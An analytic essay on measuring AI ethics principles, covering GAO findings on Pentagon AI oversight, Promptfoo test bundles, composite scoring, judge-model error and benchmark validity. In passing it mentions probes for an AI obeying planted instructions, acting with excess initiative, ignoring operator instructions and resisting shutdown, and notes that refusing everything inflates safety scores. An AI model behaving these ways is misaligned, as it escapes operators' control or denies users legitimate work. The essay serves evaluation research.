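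GAO's October 2026 audit examined these human arrangements. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026 the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised positions for this work, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were still incomplete in April. Officials said that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organising council meetings.

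Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap in meetings that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating work from the implementation plan. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that sets out its members' roles or how often it must meet.

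GAO notes that in August 2025 the department placed its chief AI officer under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officer had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

If a contractor had run the Responsible bundle on an unchanged chatbot every month while the council was not meeting, the results would have stayed the same, apart from random variation, even after the meetings resumed.

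GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for Responsible AI. Four respondents also said that their offices had not identified operational risks.

GAO warns that its ten cases can't represent all 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026. A vacant post doesn't prove that anyone used AI carelessly, and monthly council meetings don't necessarily improve anyone's judgment. The "Responsible AI" programme also covers all five principles, so its staffing relates only partly to the "Responsible" one. Still, unclear roles and missing staff are directly relevant to whether people remain responsible for AI, and the four probes cannot detect either problem.

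### Governable

"Governable" is partly about the system itself, so probes can test more of it. The next table lists the four facets of the official text.

| Facet | Closest probes |
|---|---|
| The system does what its designers intended | Off-topic work; abandoning the operator's standing instructions |
| Someone or something detects unintended consequences | None |
| The system avoids unintended consequences | Excess initiative; obeying planted instructions |
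| People can disengage it or switch it off | None |

The four remaining probes concern user roles, user privileges, access to data and disclosure of tools. They test what a user or attacker can obtain from the system, which is a security question, and the official text puts security under "reliable". If every security failure counted as an unintended consequence, almost any test would belong under "governable".

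Promptfoo's introduction to the bundle requires systems to let operators "shut down unsafe behavior", but none of the eight probes is named for shutdown. Automated testing could fill much of this gap, unlike those under "Traceable". Suppose the maintenance assistant can also order spare parts. A tester could ask it for ten orders, press the stop button after the third, and record how long it takes to stop, how many more orders it sends, and whether the stock records still add up. The tester could repeat this with the assistant stuck in a loop or cut off from the network.

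Such a test has to measure what the system does. Asking a model whether it would accept being switched off produces only a statement about shutdown, and the stop button may be separate software that the model has no information about.

Other parts of the facet depend on people. Somebody must have the authority to stop the system, notice when it needs stopping, and know how the work will continue without it. The Defense Innovation Board recommended that designers catalogue the ways a system might fail and build it so that people can safely interrupt or isolate it. It also wanted systems to detect when they are operating outside their intended use, and then ask a person for guidance or halt.

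The Board did not want every system to have an off switch that works at every moment. It pointed out that the department may already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. A shutdown test therefore requires the owner to state when stopping the system should still be possible.

### Probes that count twice

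Three of the 25 probes count towards two principles each: Responsible and Governable share two, and Traceable and Reliable share one.

Using the same probe under two principles is reasonable when the behaviour it tests matters to both. An agent that acts without permission takes a decision away from people and also escapes their control. The Defense Innovation Board noted a similar connection when it wrote that access logs, which it discussed under traceability, also reinforce responsibility. Sharing a probe does no harm as long as the other probes distinguish the two headings and readers don't mistake one fault for two. At five prompts per probe, a system that failed only the prompts for excess initiative, but failed all of them, would score 75% under "Responsible" and 87.5% under "Governable", which a reader might take for two separate weaknesses.

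It is possible to work out how closely two headings would agree just because they share probes. Suppose each heading's score is the average of its probe results, and that across many systems these results vary by the same amount and independently of one another. Let one heading have m probes and the other n, with k in common. If σ² is the variance of a single probe's results, the averages have variances σ²/m and σ²/n. Their covariance comes only from the shared probes and equals kσ²/(mn). Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations gives

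correlation = k/√(mn)

This correlation is 2/√(4 × 8), or about 0.35, for Responsible and Governable, and 1/√(4 × 7), or about 0.19, for Traceable and Reliable. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two headings in a pair were the same measurement.

The formula puts neither pair close to that, but it assumes that every probe varies. Suppose a company compares several simple chatbots that have no tools, user accounts or outside documents to read. They will pass several of the Governable probes automatically. If they also pass all the other unshared probes under both headings, they can differ only on the shared probes, which cover excess initiative and off-topic work. The correlation between the two headings is then exactly 1. A buyer might conclude that responsible systems are also governable, when both scores vary only because of the same shared results.

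A publisher can guard against this by reporting each heading with and without its shared probes.

### Output tests as indirect evidence

A defender of the bundles could accept all these gaps and still keep the headings by arguing that failed tests are symptoms of a hidden fault, like those doctors and engineers often rely on. For example, a team that keeps poor records may be more likely to build a system that invents sources, so the Traceable probes could be indirect evidence of how well the team keeps records.

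The Defense Innovation Board gives this reply some support. It observed that nobody can trace all the data behind a system that keeps learning after release. As one remedy, it suggested automatically testing such a system with hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness and changes in the system's environment. It thought the results could provide "a sufficient history of system operation".

Such a history helps with traceability only if somebody keeps it, and it helps whether the system passed or failed. A system that fails 40% of its tests but has a complete log of them is easier to trace than one that passes every test but has no log. Ranking these two systems by their pass rates under "Traceable" would put the less traceable one first.

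Passing the probes supports the wider claim about records only to the extent that well-documented systems pass more often than poorly documented ones. Suppose half of all systems have good documentation, and 80% of those pass, compared with 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a system has good documentation from 50% to 57% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)). A publisher could estimate the two pass rates by having auditors examine the records of several dozen systems and running the probes on each. Promptfoo's page on the bundles includes no such comparison.

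Passing the Traceable probes could even go with less traceability in the official sense, if the companies with the best models also disclose the least about them. A team that builds its assistant on a leading commercial model may get few invented sources but learn very little about how the company made the model. Bot Mutiny reports that one Air Force response to GAO's survey said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

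The indirect argument works better for "governable" than for "responsible". A system that obeys instructions hidden in a document is already outside its operator's control, and the probe detects this directly. For "responsible", we can infer little about people from a failed probe until we know what they did next. They showed care if they found the excess initiative before release and fixed it, but may have lacked care if they released the system unchanged.

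### Coverage across the field

Promptfoo is only one firm, but two reviews found narrow coverage in research on testing too.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched the computing literature for ways to measure 11 ethics principles and found 791 measures in 257 papers.

| Principle | Measures | Share of all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
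| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven, including responsibility | 79 | 10.0% |

Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90% of the measures. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few measures count towards more than one principle.

Most of the measures examine a model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%). Fewer examine how users interact with the output (25.4%) or the data that goes into the system (16.2%). Only 26.9% have a stated criterion for interpreting the result, such as equal rates across groups, and few of those include a discussion of where to set the threshold. The researchers found no case in which anyone had linked a measure of a single component to harm that users experienced.

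Fairness may have so many measures partly because people define it in so many ways, and 367 measures could still miss some aspects of it. The main search covered papers up to August 2023, and the researchers stopped collecting studies in February 2024, so the counts leave out most work on today's AI agents. The researchers also searched computing papers, which made them more likely to find formulas than audits or interviews.

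Some researchers covered by the review measured people's understanding, for example by asking whether they agreed with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made". To test "traceable" as officially worded, a tester could ask a system's staff the same thing. Since people tend to overrate their understanding, a stricter test would show staff ten unfamiliar cases and ask what the system will do with each.

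*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance. Another 33 look for new ways to trigger a known type of failure, and only seven go beyond that. For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures. Just 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm.

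Yu and colleagues also report that only 72 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state their own limitations, such as the chance that test material has leaked into a model's training data. Readers have to find the limitations of the rest themselves. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative trends, but even if the count were off by a few, most benchmarks would still not state their limitations.

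By these standards, Promptfoo's bundles are better than many benchmarks. Promptfoo lists every probe and writes new prompts for each system, so its approach is closer to the 33 benchmarks than to the 170. But it fixes the list of faults in advance and doesn't say, on its page about the bundles, what they leave out. That matters especially for "governable", because the unintended consequences a system must avoid include some that nobody has thought of yet.

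### What each principle needs

The five defence principles differ in how much a tester can learn from the system alone.

| Principle | What tests of the system can show | What requires documents, interviews or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | How often it fails in its defined use, and under attack | Whether its use is well defined and testing continues throughout its life |
| Equitable | Differences in treatment or error rates, and stereotypes | Which steps people took against bias |
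| Governable | Whether it stays within its instructions and stops when told to | Who watches it, and who may stop it |
| Responsible | Whether it leaves decisions to people | Who holds authority, how they use it, and who answers for mistakes |
| Traceable | Whether its citations and logs are accurate | What staff understand, and whether auditors can check its development |

Output tests suit "reliable" best, if they include ordinary work as well as attacks. "Equitable" and "governable" need both output tests and other evidence, because each makes demands on both the system and the people around it. For "responsible" and "traceable", output tests can only supplement the other evidence. A publisher that offers only output tests could give those two test bundles narrower names, such as "Unauthorised actions" and "Invented or uncheckable claims".

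AI Verify relies on documents for most of its process checks, but these are also incomplete evidence, since a policy can exist without anyone following it. In GAO's survey, nine of the department's ten parts had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. Yet EconoTimes reports that three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. At least two of the three must have come from parts whose guidance provided for an oversight body or soon would. An auditor who read only the guidance would not have learned of their uncertainty.

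## What a single score for a principle means

Even if a suite tested every part of a principle, most readers would see only one number for it. COMPL-AI, for example, reduces its benchmark results to one score between 0 and 1 for each principle in the EU's AI Act. Two very different systems can both score 0.80. How to interpret that score depends first on whether one underlying attribute produced all the results.

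### Reflective and formative models

In a reflective model, the construct causes the results. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of workers' sense of autonomy, which affects how they respond to items such as "Making my own decisions". Each result has the form

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

where ξ is the construct, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on result i, and δᵢ is everything else that affects that result, including random error. Because the results share a cause, they should correlate. They are also partly interchangeable, so dropping one makes the measurement less precise but doesn't change its meaning.

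In a formative model, the results make up the construct. Overall job satisfaction, for instance, could consist of satisfaction with pay, colleagues and supervisors. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The components of job satisfaction need not correlate, since people can like their colleagues and resent their pay. But leaving out pay changes what "job satisfaction" means. Changing the components' weights does too, as Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

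Bollen and Bauldry, in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, distinguish two kinds of measure that people call formative. In the first, the indicators cause the thing being measured. Divorce and job changes, for example, cause stress, and researchers can try to estimate how much each contributes. In the second, a composite, such as an average of probe results, the coefficients are weights that somebody applies, and the total is a convenient summary.

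The Apgar score for newborn babies is a well-known formative index. Staff give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (skin colour, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing) and add them up. The signs are not equally important, according to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, but Virginia Apgar left them unweighted so that staff could easily work out the score while caring for the baby. She also checked the score against outcomes by comparing deaths among babies with very low and very high scores.

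In *The Apgar score and race*, Jackson (2025) writes that once people forgot how the score was built, they began to treat it as a measure of one underlying condition. They used it to diagnose oxygen deprivation after the fact and to predict individual children's later development. Professional bodies have warned against such uses since 1986.

### Which model fits the principles

A reflective model is plausible for a single probe. One tendency to invent sources could cause failures on many prompts, so a tester could replace some prompts without changing what the probe measures.

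It is less plausible that a whole principle is a single attribute, as the uneven results on reliability and the separate kinds of bias under "Equitable" suggested. All five principles look more like lists of requirements. "Governable" includes both resisting planted instructions and stopping when told to, which may depend on separate pieces of software. The official versions of "responsible" and "traceable" combine the work of different people, such as commanders, engineers and record-keepers.

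A publisher could still argue that all the security probes, for example, reflect one general weakness. To support that claim, it would need to show across many systems that the probe results correlate, that one factor accounts for most of the pattern, and that removing a probe leaves the ranking much the same. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked eight safety benchmarks in this way in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly, so it would be hard to defend a "safety score" for those benchmarks as a measure of one underlying trait.

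The publisher of a formative score must instead justify the list of components, as the previous section did with facets, and then the weights. Low correlations between the components don't refute the score, but they don't support it either, because, as Edwards notes, they may just mean that the tests are poor measures of a single attribute. A publisher who expected the probes to agree can't defend the score by calling it formative after they disagree.

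Edwards rejects formative measurement altogether. If a survey asked a manager for one rating of an employee's performance, dedication and helpfulness, nobody could tell which of the three the rating described. Asking three separate questions and adding up the answers creates the same ambiguity. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) replied with *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*.

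Much of this dispute is about whether a formative construct is real and can appear in a causal theory. A test publisher can avoid that question by admitting that the score summarizes contents somebody chose. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this "measurement by fiat" and gives professional accreditation as an example. Accreditation can be useful, but people who rely on it need to know the criteria. Edwards's complaint about ambiguity still applies to the total, and the remedy is to print the components beside it.

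### Mean, minimum and threshold

Suppose a suite tests two systems for bias by age, disability, gender and race. One system passes 95% of the prompts in each category except race, where it passes 35%. The other passes 80% in all four.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | What someone who chooses the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | Good results for some groups can make up for bad results for another |
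| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.80 | Only the worst result matters |
| At least 0.75 on every probe | Fail | Pass | Every group has a claim to a certain standard, and results above it earn nothing |

With the mean, three gains of 15 percentage points cancel one loss of 45. Using it therefore assumes that gains for some people can make up for losses to others. That moral assumption is doubtful here, since a person who gets worse advice because of race gains nothing when the system treats older people well. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) likewise argues that models with equal totals on HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks, can differ sharply on a specific behaviour, and that safety decisions often depend on specific behaviours.

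The minimum has the opposite fault. A system that scored 0.35 on all four probes would tie with the uneven system, although it is much worse for three of the groups. A threshold avoids both problems, but the result depends entirely on where somebody sets it. Both systems fail at 0.90 and pass at 0.30. A threshold between 0.74 and 0.76 would also separate two systems with those scores into a fail and a pass, although they are nearly the same.

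None of these rules is right for every principle. If the components are types of workshop question, weighted by how often mechanics ask them, the mean is the assistant's overall success rate, which is useful to know. It makes much less sense to average a failing score for the stop button with a good score for resisting planted instructions. A publisher could set thresholds for the essential requirements and average the rest, as long as it explains in the report which are which.

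### Weights that nobody chose

Guldimann and colleagues score every COMPL-AI benchmark from 0 to 1, then average benchmark scores into requirement scores and requirement scores into principle scores, with equal weights at each step. They justify the equal weights by noting that the AI Act never ranks one requirement above another. Their published scores show that this weighting is less neutral than it sounds, because the results depend heavily on the details of the method.

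A model's overall score depends partly on whether the average is taken over principles or over requirements. Averaged over principles, Yi-34B scores 0.75 and Mistral-7B scores 0.72. Averaged over requirements, both score 0.68. Yi-34B scored 0.36 on a test of whether a model discloses that it is an AI, while Mistral-7B scored 0.99. The requirement it tests is one of four that count towards transparency, which is one of five principles with scores, so it carries 5% of the weight in the average over principles. In the average over requirements, it is one of 11 and carries 9%.

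Averaging also lets a model make up for a complete failure. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 for transparency even though it, like every other model, scored zero for traceability. With that zero, the highest possible score is 0.75.

Missing results also change the weights, because the averages leave out benchmarks the researchers could not run. Claude 3 Opus has no score for interpretability, so traceability, where it scored zero, makes up a third of the weight in its transparency score instead of a quarter. Its transparency score is 0.64. If it had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 on interpretability, it would have scored 0.72, slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo.

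Equal weights also don't give the principles equal influence on the ranking. Edwards shows that the most variable component dominates a sum. Across the 12 models, scores for technical robustness and safety run from 0.40 to 0.83, while privacy scores run only from 0.99 to 1.00. Robustness and safety accounts for about 64% of the variation in the overall scores, although its weight is 20%. Privacy and well-being together account for about 2%.

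Guldimann and colleagues say they do not aim to rank models. A developer looking for a model's weaknesses can use the separate scores instead of the overall one.

A combined score can accidentally give extra weight to one behaviour when several of its tests reward that behaviour. Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, five reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything should score 1 on each of the five and 0 on the other, which averages 0.83 across the six. The researchers conclude that anyone who publishes a combined score should justify its weights.

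Even counting passes within one benchmark involves choosing weights. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* explains that a plain count captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability only if every prompt separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks.

#### Rankings that depend on who else is ranked

Some leaderboards replace scores with win rates. A system's win rate on a test is the share of other systems it beats, and the leaderboard averages these rates across tests. Adding a competitor can therefore change a system's position.

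Suppose system A beats system B on the first two of three tests and loses on the third, so A's mean win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. The publisher then adds systems C and D. Both do worse than A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A. A now beats all three rivals on the first two tests and none on the third, so its average is still 2/3. B beats two of its three rivals on the first two tests and all three on the third, for an average of 7/9. B now ranks above A, although neither system's answers have changed.

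*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) connects this instability to a condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, which requires the order of two options to depend only on how they compare with each other. Counting the tests on which A does at least as well as B satisfies the condition, because C and D don't affect the count. But majorities can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, and then there is no ranking.

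A mean of pass rates avoids this problem because adding a system doesn't change the other systems' means. All the objections about weights still apply to it.

### Sampling error

The component scores also have sampling error. Promptfoo's default is five prompts per probe, so four probes have only 20 prompts in total. If a system's true pass rate is 80% on each probe and the prompts are independent, the standard error of the mean score is about 9 percentage points.

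Small samples distort the stricter rules more. For the same system, the lowest of the four probe scores would average only about 0.61, because taking the minimum selects the score that chance lowered most. The system would reach 0.75 on all four probes only about 30% of the time, since that requires at least four passes out of five on each. A publisher who wants to use minimums or thresholds therefore needs many more prompts per probe.

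Part of this error is run-to-run variation in the system's answers. Publishers often don't report the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Errors by the judge

Adding more prompts cannot correct a judge model's systematic mistakes. Two figures describe the judge's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of true failures it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes.

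Suppose 2% of a system's answers truly fail, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are failures and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 acceptable answers, which is 49. The reported failure rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Only 27% of the flagged answers are real failures.

In symbols, with p for the true failure rate and r for the reported one,

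r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (r + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2%. It works only if the judge does better than chance, which makes the denominator positive.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the two figures used in it. If the specificity were 0.94, the same 6.7% would imply a true failure rate of 0.8%, and if it were 0.96, a rate of 3.1%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a tester would need people to label about 1,800 acceptable answers. That is far more work than running the suite, though a publisher could do it once for each judge and type of system.

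False alarms also matter if a system must finish with no flags. The Governable bundle has 40 prompts by default. At a 5% false-alarm rate, even a perfect system would get through all 40 without a flag only about 13% of the time (0.95^40), if the judge's errors were independent.

If the judge is equally accurate on every system, its errors distort the reported failure rates but not the systems' ranking. That condition can fail, for instance if a judge is more likely to flag answers written in one model's style. The two judges in Anthropic's even-handedness test disagreed most about Llama 4. Suppose a second system fails 4% of the time but the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.98. The second system's reported rate is then 5.5%, so it looks better than the first system despite failing twice as often.

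#### Agreement with people

Publishers sometimes defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human graders, but this figure can mislead when failures are rare. The judge in the example agrees with a correct human grader on 94.9% of answers, while a judge that passed everything would agree on 98% and never find a failure. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.40 for the first judge and zero for the second. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful, however, because a tester can use them to correct the score.

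The figures also have to come from the right kind of label, because a judge that reliably detects a wrong torque value may be poor at detecting a stereotype. In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban warn that using language models as evaluators can add uncertainty unless someone checks them against human judgement or the task itself. The survey also includes evidence that judge models may favour their own output.

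The human standard for ethics-related labels is also uncertain, as Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's relabelling of ETHICS showed. If careful graders disagree, a judge's specificity can be high or low depending on whose labels are used. A publisher should therefore report how often the human graders disagreed with one another and what instructions they had.

A score needs both consistent grading and construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes are separate requirements. For example, a judge model could agree perfectly with people about stereotypes and still miss unequal salary advice.

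## Whether tests with the same label agree

Two publishers may give different tests the same name. If both tests measure how equitable AI systems are, they should roughly agree on which systems are more equitable. Such agreement is called convergent evidence. A publisher also needs discriminant evidence, which shows that two tests of equity agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of something else, such as reliability.

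### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out how to check convergent and discriminant validity together. They point out that every psychological test combines a trait with a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates, and that both affect the score. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The matrix is the table of correlations between all the resulting tests.

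Suppose a publisher tests 50 systems for two principles, "reliable" and "equitable", in two formats. In one format, the system answers multiple-choice questions and software checks its answers against a key. In the other, it writes freely and a judge model grades the reply. These four tests make six pairs. The correlations below are invented to show two possible results.

| Pair of tests | What the two share | Good evidence | Method effect |
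|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (choice) and Reliable (judge) | Principle | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Equitable (choice) and Equitable (judge) | Principle | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Reliable (choice) and Equitable (choice) | Format | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reliable (judge) and Equitable (judge) | Format | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Reliable (choice) and Equitable (judge) | Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Equitable (choice) and Reliable (judge) | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |

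In the "good evidence" column, tests of the same principle agree well despite their different formats, and they agree better than tests that share only a format or share neither. In the "method effect" column, a system's score depends mostly on how well it handles the format. The two tests of equity barely agree, but a test of equity and a test of reliability agree strongly (0.65) when the same judge grades both. Someone who saw only the two judge-graded tests might conclude that reliable systems tend to be equitable.

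Campbell and Fiske gauge a method effect by comparing how strongly different traits correlate when measured by the same method and by different methods. Here, the correlations in the bad case average about 0.68 with the same method and 0.10 with different methods, compared with 0.33 and 0.18 in the good case. With three or more traits, they also expect the traits to correlate in the same pattern whatever the method.

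They surveyed published studies and found strong method effects in almost all of them. In data from 1934, pupils' ratings of one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but at only 0.10 to 0.16 with word-association tests of the same traits. Correlations can also be too high. Parts of a well-known test of "social intelligence" correlated with parts of a test of general mental alertness at least as strongly as with one another, which left little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

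Campbell and Fiske consider several explanations for why two tests of a trait might disagree. Both tests may be poor, or one may measure some other trait. The trait may also not be a single thing, in which case researchers should rethink the concept instead of throwing out a test.

### Safety tests that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, an early large study of AI safety tests, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at one kind of discriminant evidence by asking whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, which captured about 71% of the variation in those tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the rankings.

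| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.66 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
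| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The average correlation between capability tests was about 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were no more distinct from capability than the capability tests were from each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

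A publisher could reasonably file either AdvGLUE or a jailbreak test under "Robust" or "Reliable", but more capable models tended to do better on AdvGLUE and somewhat worse on jailbreaks.

Even the scoring formula can change what a test measures. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two common measures of calibration were compared with accuracy across models on the same set of questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

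Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on each safety test with the models' capability. They did not systematically check whether safety tests with the same label agreed with one another, and the models they tested are now old.

### Fifty-six benchmarks on 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests with the same label agree in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A proper matrix needs every concept tested in every format, and AI benchmarks do not cover all those combinations. There is also no accepted, validated test of bias or refusal to compare new ones with. The researchers therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks.

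They collected 56 benchmarks, 17 that test capabilities and 39 that test safety. For each benchmark they noted the phrase its makers used for what it measures, then gave similar phrases a shared label. For example, one benchmark's "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's "content safety dataset" both became "safety detection", meaning the ability to recognise unsafe text. If HELM, a large existing collection, already had a category for a benchmark, they used that category. This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

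They ran the benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families, using up to 1,000 questions from each, and then dropped eight benchmarks. Four were too easy to separate the best models from the middling ones. The other four seemed to rank models by how well they followed formatting instructions. One of these required a one-word answer to every question, but the correct answers to 52 of its 1,000 questions were two words long, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

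For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues correlated the rankings of models on every pair of benchmarks. They also looked at individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer simply right or wrong. Here they used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that system m answers question i correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

where θₘ is the system's level on a hidden trait and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks they fitted this formula twice, once with a single trait for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They held back a fifth of the answers and checked how well each version predicted them. Their yardstick, AUC, is the probability that the version gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. A large gain from separate traits suggests that the two benchmarks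 measure different things.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

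Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models much more similarly than safety benchmarks with the same label did, with correlations 0.29 higher on average. Agreement was weakest among the bias, refusal and safety-detection benchmarks, where correlations were often near zero or negative, and two tests of "bias" could rank the same models in nearly opposite orders.

The capability labels have a different weakness, in that benchmarks with different labels agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label, except for summarisation. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" tests agree, but there is little evidence that they measure two different things.

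#### The pull of the format

The clearest method effect appears in tests of bias against particular groups. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias are real, distinct attributes of models, two gender tests from different benchmarks should instead agree better than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark.

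Desai and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how strongly a shared format and a shared concept each predict the similarity of two benchmarks. They divided benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that software matches to a key, and free answers that a judge model grades. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they used only two formats, judge-graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero.

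These regression figures are weaker evidence than they look. The regression covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and judge models produced nine of the ten refusal scores but none of the others. There is therefore little data for separating the effect of judge grading from the effect of testing refusal. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the other refusal tests. This fits a method effect, but it is only one test.

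The judge used to score replies can also create disagreement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave four small models extra training on everyday tasks and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. One model, trained on multiple-choice science questions, answered many of the unsafe questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Even on models with more coherent answers, Llama Guard's measure of harmfulness did not agree with another judge's measure of refusal, so a developer's conclusion about the effect of training could depend on which judge it chose.

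### What BBQ and DecodingTrust-Fair measure

For each of two bias benchmarks, Desai and colleagues took its average correlation with benchmarks of another concept, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. A positive result means the benchmark is closer to the other concept than to bias. BBQ-accuracy was closer to reasoning, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), and DecodingTrust-Fair was closer to knowledge, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24).

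The questions suggest why. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built from short passages about pairs of people. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no other relevant information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A fuller version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old.

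Accuracy is the share of right answers, and it ignores which wrong answers a model gives. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a bias score. For ambiguous questions it is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2b/n − 1)

where n is the number of answers that name a person and b is how many of those fit the stereotype. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 ambiguous questions right. One model's 30 errors split evenly between stereotyped answers and their opposites, so its bias score is 0.3 × 0, or zero. The other's 30 errors all fit the stereotype, so its score is 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. Their accuracy is identical.

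A model can lose accuracy through prejudice or through poor reasoning. In the fuller versions of the questions, the passage contains the answer, so they largely test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these questions correlated 0.77 with general capability, while scores on the ambiguous questions correlated −0.37. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds, which probably explains much of the resemblance to reasoning tests.

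Developers usually report a model's accuracy on BBQ instead of its bias score. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Parrish and colleagues warned that even a low bias score does not prove that a model is unbiased, because BBQ has few templates for each kind of bias and covers only stereotypes from the English-speaking United States.

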